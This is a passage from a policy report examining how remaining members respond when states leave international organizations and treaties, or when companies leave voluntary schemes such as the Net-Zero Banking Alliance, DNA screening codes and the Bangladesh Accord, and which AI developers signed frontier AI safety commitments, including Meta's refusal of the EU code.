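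A founder's exit appears more dangerous. In an average year, 0.7% of organizations died, and 5.3 times that risk is about 3.7%, so even an organization that had just lost a founder was very likely to survive the next year.

The founder result also stops being statistically significant when the researchers date each exit from the day it took effect instead of the day the state announced it. They suggest that the remaining members may have adapted by the time an exit takes effect.

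A founder's exit can also be a symptom of decline. The International Tin Council tried to keep the price of tin stable. Two of its founders, the United States and Brazil, declined to join a new agreement in 1982, and the council ended in 1990. By then new technology had reduced demand for tin, and producers outside the council were oversupplying the market. Members would have had trouble keeping the price up even if both founders had stayed.

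### The odd result for powerful states

Taken literally, a coefficient of about −37 means that a powerful member's exit makes an organization's death more than ten quadrillion times less likely. Models tend to produce coefficients this extreme when an outcome never occurs in one of the groups. Probably none, or almost none, of the organizations in the data died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit.

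Powerful states left 51 organizations, five of which eventually ceased to exist. Australia, the world's largest producer of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminum, announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association ended in 1997. The model covers only one year after each exit, so it counts the association as having survived Australia's departure.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods. Five deaths among 51 organizations is also a smaller share than the roughly one in four among all organizations. But powerful states may tend to belong to organizations that were already sturdier. The study's definition of "powerful" is also broad, since it includes any state with one of the three largest economies in an organization. These results are therefore weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps an organization.

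The researchers suggest that some powerful states leave to force reforms and then return to a stronger organization. Among states of all sizes, 40% of withdrawals ended in a return. These withdrawals were associated with a lower risk of the organization's death, and there was borderline evidence that permanent withdrawals raised that risk. This comparison is biased, though, because a state can rejoin only an organization that still exists.

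Survival is also a low standard. Some organizations, which researchers call zombies, still exist but no longer do much for their members. Others shrink a great deal without dying. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget and cut its staff. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of its reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The survival data show none of this because they record only whether an organization survived.

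### How members treat a state that leaves

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) examines whether leaving a treaty makes other states less willing to enter agreements with the state that left. In United Nations records for 1945 to 2010, Schmidt found 2,579 multilateral treaties and 572 cases in which one state left while others stayed. He focused on 222 initial exits because states that left later might have been following the example of an earlier one.

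Schmidt then took the treaties that the leaver already belonged to and counted how many of them each other state ratified per year. He matched each member of the abandoned treaty with non-members that had similar political systems, similar trade with the leaver and a similar record of joining treaties with it.

A difference-in-differences calculation compares the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among non-members. In Schmidt's simplified illustration, members join the leaving state in an average of 1.5 treaties before its exit and 0.5 afterwards, a fall of 1. The average for non-members falls from 1 to 0.5. The members' average would presumably have fallen by 0.5 too if the state had stayed, so the estimated effect of its exit is a further fall of 0.5.

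After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it over seven years, according to a manuscript of the article. Schmidt's summary of the published version gives 7–8%. An average treaty had about 25 members. Together they would have been expected to ratify 368 treaties with the leaver in that time, and after an exit they would ratify about 29 fewer.

Non-members did not significantly change their behavior, although they could all see that the state had left. So the leaver doesn't seem to get a general reputation for being unreliable. Schmidt thinks members react to having a partner end a commitment to them, and to the harm this does them. For example, France withdrew in 1966 from an agreement on the status of allied forces in NATO countries. The other members knew it intended to leave but still reacted angrily.

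Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, but exits from environmental and human rights treaties did not. Schmidt attributes the difference to the more direct harm that economic and security exits do to the other members. For example, a state that leaves a trade agreement can put tariffs on its partners' goods, whereas one that leaves a human rights treaty mostly affects its own population. Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the evidence for this pattern comes mainly from economic ones.

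This suggests that refusing leaves a state moderately worse off even if the forum imposes no penalty. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), a book by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, similarly reports that states that leave are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. However, states that left economic organizations suffered little material loss on average.

Schmidt's result is about how states cooperated with the one that left, not whether the remaining members complied. The remaining members may have lost something too, because many of the treaties they didn't ratify would have committed them to other states as well as the one that left. The records also don't include states that stop complying without announcing it.

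Later work by Schmidt, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite for its mixed results, deals more directly with what the other states do among themselves. After a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members reformed that treaty more often, apparently to keep cooperating. But states reformed similar treaties with comparable memberships less often, and this decrease was larger than the increase. Damaged relations with the state that left seem to have made those other negotiations harder. Reforms can strengthen or weaken a treaty, so the number of reforms is still an indirect measure of cooperation.

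### Whether exits spread

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in 2019 that one state's withdrawal from an organization made others more likely to leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (2026), they say that one exit does not usually prompt another. Both statements can be true because withdrawals are rare; the researchers count 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four per year across all organizations.

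Suppose an organization has 30 members, and each has a 0.2% chance of leaving in any year. If one leaves and the chance for each of the others triples to 0.6%, the chance that at least one of them leaves the next year rises from about 6% to 16%. Even with this strong contagion effect, nobody would follow in five cases out of six.

The 2026 brief adds that other states are more likely to follow powerful ones. Its main example is again UNIDO. Britain left in 2012, and eight other states followed by 2017: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. There was no similar series of exits after the United States left in the 1990s, although it was the larger contributor. Denmark, one of the eight that followed Britain, had promised extra money at that time.

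One possible reason for the difference is that several European governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis. UNIDO mostly serves poorer countries, so rich members could save money by leaving and lose few services. Each exit also left fewer donors to share the cost. It is hard to tell how many of the eight would have left if Britain had stayed.

Shared causes explain many other clusters of withdrawals. The Soviet Union and its neighbors left several global organizations between 1949 and 1952, as the Cold War began, and not simply because one of them had left first. Some clusters consist of one government leaving several organizations, as Canada did after an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

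An exit can also discourage others. After the British voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, support for European integration rose in other member states, although many observers had expected further departures. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite Walter's finding in *Brexit Domino* (2021) that a withdrawal can either encourage voters elsewhere to follow or deter them. Voters have reason to stay if they see the leaver lose trade and investment, but if the remaining members offer it generous terms, they may want the same terms. This fits the idea that members learn from a refusal what they would lose by refusing too, although the European Union controls a far more valuable market than most forums do.

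### The 66 American withdrawals

In January 2026 the United States said it would leave 66 international bodies of very different kinds, 31 in the United Nations system and 35 outside it. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a few of these, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, are on the list. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are coalitions, funds or programs. Some of the UN bodies, including the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership in them to give up.

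The United States also stayed in organizations where it has a lot of influence, such as the World Bank and the UN. A government that wants to stop a measure can sometimes do more as a member than by leaving. For example, the United States stayed in the International Maritime Organization, where it helped delay the climate rules for shipping.

Kauffmann (2026), in *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations*, worries that other states will learn to pick the commitments that suit them. She also notes that the withdrawal could leave the UN's climate convention and its scientific panel about 22% short of funds.

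### When the others' compliance keeps its value

The remaining members' response seems to depend heavily on how the refuser's conduct affects the value of their own compliance. If complying is still worthwhile for them, they have little reason to stop.

Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission, after trying for years to persuade it to lift its ban on commercial whaling. It left in mid-2019, resumed commercial hunting in its own waters and ended its hunts in the Antarctic. The remaining members kept the ban. Most of them oppose whaling or have no whaling industry, so Japan's hunting took no whales they wanted to hunt themselves and gave them no reason to start. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite the view that Japan's departure could end decades of deadlock in the commission, though members such as Norway and Iceland still reject the ban.

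The commission was more vulnerable in 1959, when several members hunted the same whales and one country could catch any whale that another left alone. Several governments threatened to leave because they were unhappy with their quotas. Britain and Japan stayed after the commission changed its policies, while the Netherlands left and returned in 1962, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The concessions helped keep the organization together, which would be a success in a study of whether organizations survive, but stocks of the largest whales kept shrinking.

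The Paris Agreement on climate change falls between these two cases. Each ton of carbon dioxide that Europe avoids emitting reduces warming by the same amount whether or not the United States is a member. But companies in countries with strict climate rules can lose business to American competitors with lower costs. The Loop's *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility* warns that American withdrawals could start a race to the bottom in carbon regulation.

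According to Kauffmann, no other state had left the Paris Agreement by January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the second American withdrawal. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, Arias also considers a wave of withdrawals unlikely. She finds that public support for global cooperation largely survives an American exit, and that the announcement mainly influences Trump's own supporters.

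But governments set their own targets and can do less without leaving, so the targets are better evidence of the withdrawal's effect than the membership list. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets, but the United States had announced its withdrawal only three weeks earlier, so other causes must explain most of the delay. That September, China promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035. This was its first target for an absolute cut across the whole economy, although many analysts thought it too weak. Nobody knows what China or the others would have promised if the United States had stayed.

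*How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, a 2020 paper by Håkon Sælen and three co-authors, used a computer simulation to study the effect of an American withdrawal. In the model, that effect depended critically on how far other countries reciprocate each other's promises and cuts. Even a temporary withdrawal made it considerably harder to limit warming to 2°C. The simulation shows what would follow if governments cooperated on the condition that others did too, but it can't show how many governments behave this way.

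### When the others have to pay more

The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and its exit took effect a year later. It had been the largest contributor, providing 20% of the budget in 2022 and 2023, according to Kauffmann. Cooperation among the remaining members was still useful, because a government that reports an outbreak quickly protects its neighbors. But those members had to pay more or accept a smaller organization.

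After the United States decided to leave the WHO, the other member states made up part of the shortfall and let the organization do without the rest. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their mandatory contributions by 20%, but they also approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had originally proposed. The increase was not simply a response to the American decision, because governments had planned since 2022 to rely more on mandatory contributions. Still, they went ahead with it while many of them were cutting foreign aid.

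One government, Argentina's, announced about two weeks after the United States that it would also leave the WHO. Its president, Javier Milei, was an ally of President Trump and had his own complaints about how the WHO had handled the COVID-19 pandemic. The American exit may have encouraged him, but a shared outlook could explain both decisions.

Other members meanwhile completed an agreement on preparing for pandemics. In May 2025, 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against, and 11 abstained. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a binding treaty of this scope might not have been possible had the United States stayed. If so, the American exit deepened cooperation among the remaining members, though it left fewer countries cooperating.

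The timing makes this explanation less convincing. Governments had been negotiating for about three years, and the United States took part until a few months before the vote. The other members then adopted the treaty without settling one of the hardest questions, which they left for a separate annex: how countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens should benefit from the resulting vaccines.

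### When compliance becomes dangerous

States may leave a treaty when a country that refused to join makes it more dangerous to keep, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined, and all cited the growing military threat from Russia.

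Russia's refusal to sign cannot alone explain these departures, because all five states joined while Russia was outside the treaty. Russia then invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines there on a large scale. This gave the five governments more reason to fear an attack and to want mines that could slow one down. For them, complying with the ban now meant a much larger loss of security than when they joined.

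The departures fit this explanation because they came from one region. If members had left because the treaty had lost its authority, or because they resented doing more than Russia, exits should have been more widespread. For the roughly 160 remaining members, most of which are far from Russia, the ban still protects civilians and does little to weaken national defence.

Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, so fear of Russia doesn't fully explain the five departures. The five governments may also have influenced each other. In March 2025, the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's government announced its own plan two weeks later. Acting together probably made the decision easier to defend at home and abroad. Each government may also have worried that its stretch of the border would be the only one without mines.

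The treaty forbids reservations, so a government that wanted mines only for its eastern border had to leave. A more flexible treaty might have kept the five as members, still required to clear old minefields and help victims. But an exception for states that feel threatened would have allowed mines where armies are most likely to use them.

A state at war has even less freedom to leave the treaty. If it is still in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. Ukraine instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Other parties formally objected, and Responsible Statecraft argues that under the law of treaties these objections should have prevented the suspension from taking effect. The UN's disarmament chief left the members to settle the dispute. Even governments that sympathized with Ukraine had a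 reason to object, since a ban that members can suspend once a war begins gives civilians little protection during wars, when they need it most.

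## What happened in voluntary industry schemes

The five governments that left the landmine ban feared an attack, whereas companies that leave a voluntary scheme are more likely to fear lost business or a lawsuit. Because these companies compete for customers, as AI developers do, their schemes show how commercial pressure affects the members that stay.

### A banking alliance that closed

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with United Nations backing. At its peak it had nearly 150 members holding more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. They also had to align their financing with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it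 quits after defections*.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. By 7 January 2025, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had also left. Terra Daily reports that Canadian and Japanese lenders followed.

In April 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance stopped requiring its members to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. On 27 August the steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN finance initiative that hosted the alliance. The members agreed, and the alliance closed at the start of October.

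Each exit appears to have prompted the next, but the banks also faced a common threat. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). Nineteen state attorneys general had demanded documents from the six American banks in 2022. All six stayed for two more years, so the state investigations alone weren't enough to drive them out. Trump's victory made it more likely that the federal government would investigate too, and each bank could have left for that reason regardless of what the others did. The large Canadian, Japanese and European banks that left later also do business in the United States.

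Imitation probably played some part. Barclays said that after most of the global banks had left, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. This explanation is consistent with conditional cooperation, though it is also easier to give publicly than fear of American politicians.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar scheme for investment firms, carried on for two years after Vanguard, the world's second-largest asset manager, left in December 2022. It suspended its activities soon after BlackRock, the largest, left in January 2025, according to ESG Dive (2025). In October 2025 it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025). BlackRock's size may explain some of the difference, but the change in American politics probably explains more.

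The antitrust allegations also help explain why looser rules didn't save the banking alliance. Loosening the rules can win back a party only if it objects to the rules, and a bank accused of joining an illegal agreement faces legal risk for being a member, however little membership requires.

The end of the alliance may not have changed lending much, because the members' commitments may have had little effect on it. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) found that banks with net-zero commitments had not reduced their lending to high-emission industries more than other banks had.

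### Rival codes for screening DNA

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA online. To stop someone from buying the genes of a dangerous virus, a supplier can compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens and check who the customer is. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by the mid-2000s many American and European suppliers did this voluntarily, but a few refused.

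In 2008 an association of five German companies drafted a common code that required a human expert to assess any suspicious match found by screening software. In 2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed a cheaper system in which software would check orders against a fixed list without needing an expert. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer who helped draft the German code, called the dispute "a standards war that is a race to the bottom", in remarks reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

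The cheaper system met "considerable resistance" because it would have caught less than the methods already in use, and its supporters had backed down by September, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Large customers may have been among those who resisted, since a drug company has little to gain from a supplier known for carelessness. But the article doesn't identify them as a source of the resistance, and pressure from other suppliers or from officials could also explain why the supporters backed down.

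The association finished its code that November. Its five members and a company in Shanghai adopted it. Geneart and another large supplier, Blue Heron, declined because the code left technical decisions to an expert group that didn't answer to the companies. Two weeks later they joined DNA2.0 and two others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The five founders had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

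The consortium's protocol was almost the same as the code its founders had refused. It even required a human expert to review suspicious orders, a step DNA2.0 and Geneart had tried to avoid. Lok reports in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that John Mulligan, Blue Heron's chief scientific officer, had predicted at the November meeting that the companies "might not all sign the same document" but that the result would be the same. The refusal mainly changed who controlled the standard. Smaller suppliers had helped to write the German code, but they had no say in how the consortium would revise its protocol.

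### Suppliers that still don't screen

The two codes did not bind companies that had joined neither. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, cites expert estimates that suppliers still don't screen 20% of synthetic DNA orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that suppliers that don't screen avoid a modest cost, which gives them an advantage over those that do.

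Most of that cost comes from checking customers. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and AI-assisted review cost $1.18. The supplier pays for the check, but the public gets most of the benefit. Suppliers also think the risk is small, because nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA.

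The consortium's members have kept screening for more than fifteen years even though others free ride, and many have asked governments to make screening compulsory. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a supplier writes, "Companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them". In June 2026, the heads of several AI developers joined leaders of American DNA companies in a public letter, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calling for a law to require screening.

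Screening by some suppliers is less effective if an attacker can find one that doesn't screen. Issues in Science and Technology takes the view that even one such supplier reduces security everywhere. IFP disagrees, arguing that an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks being reported to the police. In its model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but screening becomes much more effective once the share passes 50 or 60%. IFP recommends a target of 80%.

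The industry may be further from that target than the 20% estimate suggests, because the estimate is a share of orders and the target is a share of companies. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. If a few large ones handle most orders, the share of companies that screen could be well below 80%. Publishing a list of suppliers that screen is a common way to reward members and embarrass refusers, but the model also implies that such a list could help an attacker find the suppliers that don't.

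The US government has used research funding to put pressure on suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids. In 2024 it made grants conditional on buying from suppliers that follow its screening rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. IFP interviewed at least one German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for these grants. In May 2025 a new president ordered agencies to revise or replace the rules, and the replacement came out in November 2026.

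NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that under the new policy, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, and can lose their eligibility for up to five years if they don't. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the suppliers with disguised orders. But a supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

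### Two schemes for factories in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. By 23 May more than 40 clothing companies had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013).

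Walmart and Gap declined to join the Accord. Gap objected to the legal liability it might face in American courts, and Walmart said it would carry out its own inspections. In July they and 15 other companies announced a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The table compares the two schemes. Some of the details come from campaigners who favored the Accord, including the Clean Clothes Campaign and the Worker Rights Consortium (*Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart Gap Plan a Sham*).

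| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, July 2013 | About 75, mostly European | 17, from North America |
| Control | Companies and unions jointly | Mainly companies |
| If a company breaks its promise | Worker representatives can start legal enforcement | Expulsion |
| Money for repairs | Companies must ensure that factories have enough | Members may offer loans |
| Factories to inspect | About 1,500 | About 630 |

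The refusal didn't drive companies out of the Accord, which grew to more than 200 signatories. They had signed for five years, and the unions showed that the contract was enforceable by taking two brands to arbitration, one of which settled for more than $2 million. The Accord also barred its members from buying from more than 100 factories that failed to cooperate.

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that the Accord had removed more than 97,000 hazards at over 1,600 factories by 2018. The Accord and the Alliance both reported that factories had fixed more than 80% of the problems inspectors found. But many factories were late in finishing. About half of the Alliance's 666 factories had completed their repairs by then, compared with roughly a tenth of the Accord's.

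Those figures, which seem to favor the voluntary scheme, aren't a fair comparison, because the Alliance had fewer factories and the two schemes counted progress differently. Many factories also supplied members of both schemes, so the Accord's inspectors and money contributed to some of the Alliance's results. In *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety* (November 2016), four labor groups accused the Alliance of publishing "rosy status reports" about factories with deadly hazards.

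Still, the Alliance did more than its critics had expected of a scheme with such weak penalties. Its members had declined the Accord just after their customers had seen the ruins of Rana Plaza on television, so they needed results from their own approach. In late 2013 the two schemes also agreed on common technical standards for inspections, which made it harder for the Alliance to compete by demanding less.

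Workers in factories outside both schemes were probably worse off. Together, the two schemes covered only about 63% of workers in factories producing for export, according to NYU Stern (2017). The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. The Accord's members had signed a second agreement in 2017, which took effect in 2018. An international agreement followed in 2021, and they later extended it to Pakistan.

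### The European disinformation code

The European Union's code of practice on disinformation dates from 2018. Online platforms, advertisers and others strengthened it in 2022, promising to work with fact-checkers and stop false stories from earning advertising money. Twitter, now called X, left in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it, and gave no detailed public reason. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed.

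After leaving the code, X was still bound by the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms that August and requires them to reduce serious risks from their services. Following the code is one way to show that they are doing so. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The fine was for misleading verification badges and other transparency failures, not for leaving the code.

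Other platforms reduced their commitments in January 2025, twenty months after X left. Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos because doing so was not appropriate or effective for its services. Democracy Reporting International, a research group, counted nearly a third fewer commitments from the large platforms than in 2022.

X's example is unlikely to be the main reason, given the delay. The code was about to become a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and from July 2025 independent auditors would check whether platforms kept their commitments. A platform that wasn't doing everything it had promised therefore had a reason to reduce its commitments. American politics had also changed, and Meta had just announced the end of its fact-checking program in the United States.

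The law kept most of the large platforms in the code, but it may also have led them to drop some of their promises. This would follow from Downs and colleagues' argument about treaties, because enforcement discourages parties from signing deep commitments they don't intend to keep. The EU has since used a similar design, a voluntary code backed by a law, for general-purpose AI.

### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

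Participation can be high even if a scheme does little. The American chemical industry's association launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt environmental and safety practices, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

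*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted the reputation without doing the work. The comparison can't detect any improvement that Responsible Care prompted in non-members.

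Results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that participation reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about two-thirds. A scheme without penalties may work better for practices that also protect the company. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and can injure its staff, whereas neighbors bear much of the harm from routine pollution.

This motive was stronger in the US nuclear industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators believed another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams of experienced staff inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute reports the grades to the companies' chief executives in front of their peers. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant is a member.

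An operator that wanted to leave the institute would have trouble getting insurance. The operators jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage, and it requires its customers to be members. Because they share each other's losses, every operator has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists conditional coverage and premiums that reflect each customer's risk among the ways insurers can improve safety. He also warns that insurance can reduce safety, since an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business.

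The institute's pressure on plants is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut them down. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, the institute sent a harsh report to the owner's board, and top executives soon left. Unplanned shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer in the two decades after Three Mile Island, but the commission also tightened its rules in those years, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the institute.

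### Why some schemes held

The table sets out the conditions that seem most likely to explain the different outcomes.

| Scheme | Buyers or insurers insist | Role of government | Independent checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking alliance | Few | Hostile in the US | Weak | Closed |
| DNA screening | Some, because of US grants | Grant conditions | Weak until now | Large suppliers kept screening |
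| Bangladesh Accord | Yes, brands cut off unsafe factories | Courts can enforce the contract | Strong | Renewed and extended |
| Disinformation code | Few | Law behind the code | Audits from 2025 | Fewer commitments |
| Responsible Care | Few at first | General pollution law | None at first | Little effect on emissions |
| Nuclear institute | Yes, the insurer | Regulator can close plants | Strong | Every operator stayed |

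Six well-known cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. For example, the two schemes with the strongest checks also had someone who could cut off business.

Having few members seems to help less than one might expect. Five companies with most of the market agreed on a DNA protocol, but the disinformation code shrank even though only a handful of large platforms mattered. The Accord held with more than 200 companies. Their number mattered less because they were bound by a contract, so a company couldn't simply stop complying when it saw another do less.

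The effect of government involvement also depended on more than whether a law existed. American officials threatened banks for cooperating on climate, and AI companies that agree on safety practices must also consider antitrust law. European officials gave the disinformation code legal weight, and platforms responded by promising less. The nuclear regulator had more success partly because an operator couldn't escape its authority by leaving the institute or negotiating a weaker promise.

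None of the six schemes provides good evidence that one company's refusal was enough to make the others stop complying. The banking alliance comes closest, but its members all faced the same political threat. DNA suppliers had a direct commercial reason to copy competitors that don't screen, but the large ones kept screening. Screening cost them little, however, and a safety practice that delayed a product by months would be a harder test of whether companies keep complying.

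## What happened when AI developers declined

Four frameworks with public lists of signatories give some evidence on whether AI developers copy a rival that refuses a safety commitment. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and the Paris Call followed six weeks later.

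| | Seoul commitments | European code | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks are too high | Chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | Internal controls, internal checks, outside auditor, board committee | Disclose risks, allow independent tests, be able to shut models down, share warnings |
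| Companies | 16, later 20 | About 25 by August 2025, plus xAI in part | 6 | 9 or 10 |
| Declined or absent | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Meta; xAI for two chapters | Microsoft, Amazon | Google, Meta; the US and China |
| Stated reason | No clear public reason | Legal uncertainty, overreach | No clear public reason | US opposition to global control of AI; companies' reasons unclear |
| Legal backing | None | EU AI Act | None | None |
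| Consequence of staying out | None | More questions from the regulator | None | None |

### Who signed what

The next table shows how ten developers responded. The accord column is based on Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and the Paris column is based on the Canadian government's list, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces. The European column gives positions at the start of August 2025.

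| Developer | Seoul | European code | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
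| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed every framework. Most other developers signed only some, so dividing the industry into cooperators and refusers would be misleading. Some of the gaps are easy to explain. For example, the accord came out of a lunch for American executives, while Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian.

### Missed deadlines after Seoul

In Seoul, each company promised to set a limit on the risks it would tolerate from its models, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that limit. It also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining how it would do this. The companies set their own limits, so two signatories could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

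Sixteen companies signed at first, and Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, but neither seems to have refused publicly, and the organizers may not have asked them. Both were among the 17 companies that signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024.

DeepSeek nevertheless provides a rough test of whether an absent rival weakens the others' compliance. On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the deadline, it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Developers that feared losing customers now had more reason to put off their frameworks. Yet Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February. Competition from outside the agreement didn't stop them from publishing. But writing a policy doesn't delay a product, and competition could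 still have affected how carefully they tested their models.

Other signatories did less than they had promised. By the end of 2025, about 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Those that had not included Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu. xAI published a draft as the Paris summit opened and said it would finish within three months, but it took six. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied.

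These lapses don't look like reactions to another company's refusal to sign. A company that never published a framework had no earlier practice to abandon, and it faced no penalty for missing the deadline. Some signatories' policies do let their safeguards depend on what rivals do, but a general clause about rivals is not evidence that a company responded to a rival's refusal to sign.

No signatory appears to have formally left the Seoul commitments. In November 2026, the Paris Call text published by the Élysée still named the commitments as part of its groundwork. This shows that they kept some standing, but not that companies were following them.

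### Meta's refusal in Europe

The European code is a better test because one large developer refused it publicly while others were still deciding. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it must assess severe risks before release, report on them to the European Commission, and usually have outside experts evaluate the model. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

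On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission released the final text of the EU's AI Code of Practice, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the company would not sign it. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, the EU law it is meant to help companies follow. He also thought it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build products on them.

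The objection about scope has some basis, because the code is more specific than the act and sometimes stricter. The act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it sets no deadline in days and lets developers do much of the testing themselves. But vague legal duties also create uncertainty, which a detailed code can reduce.

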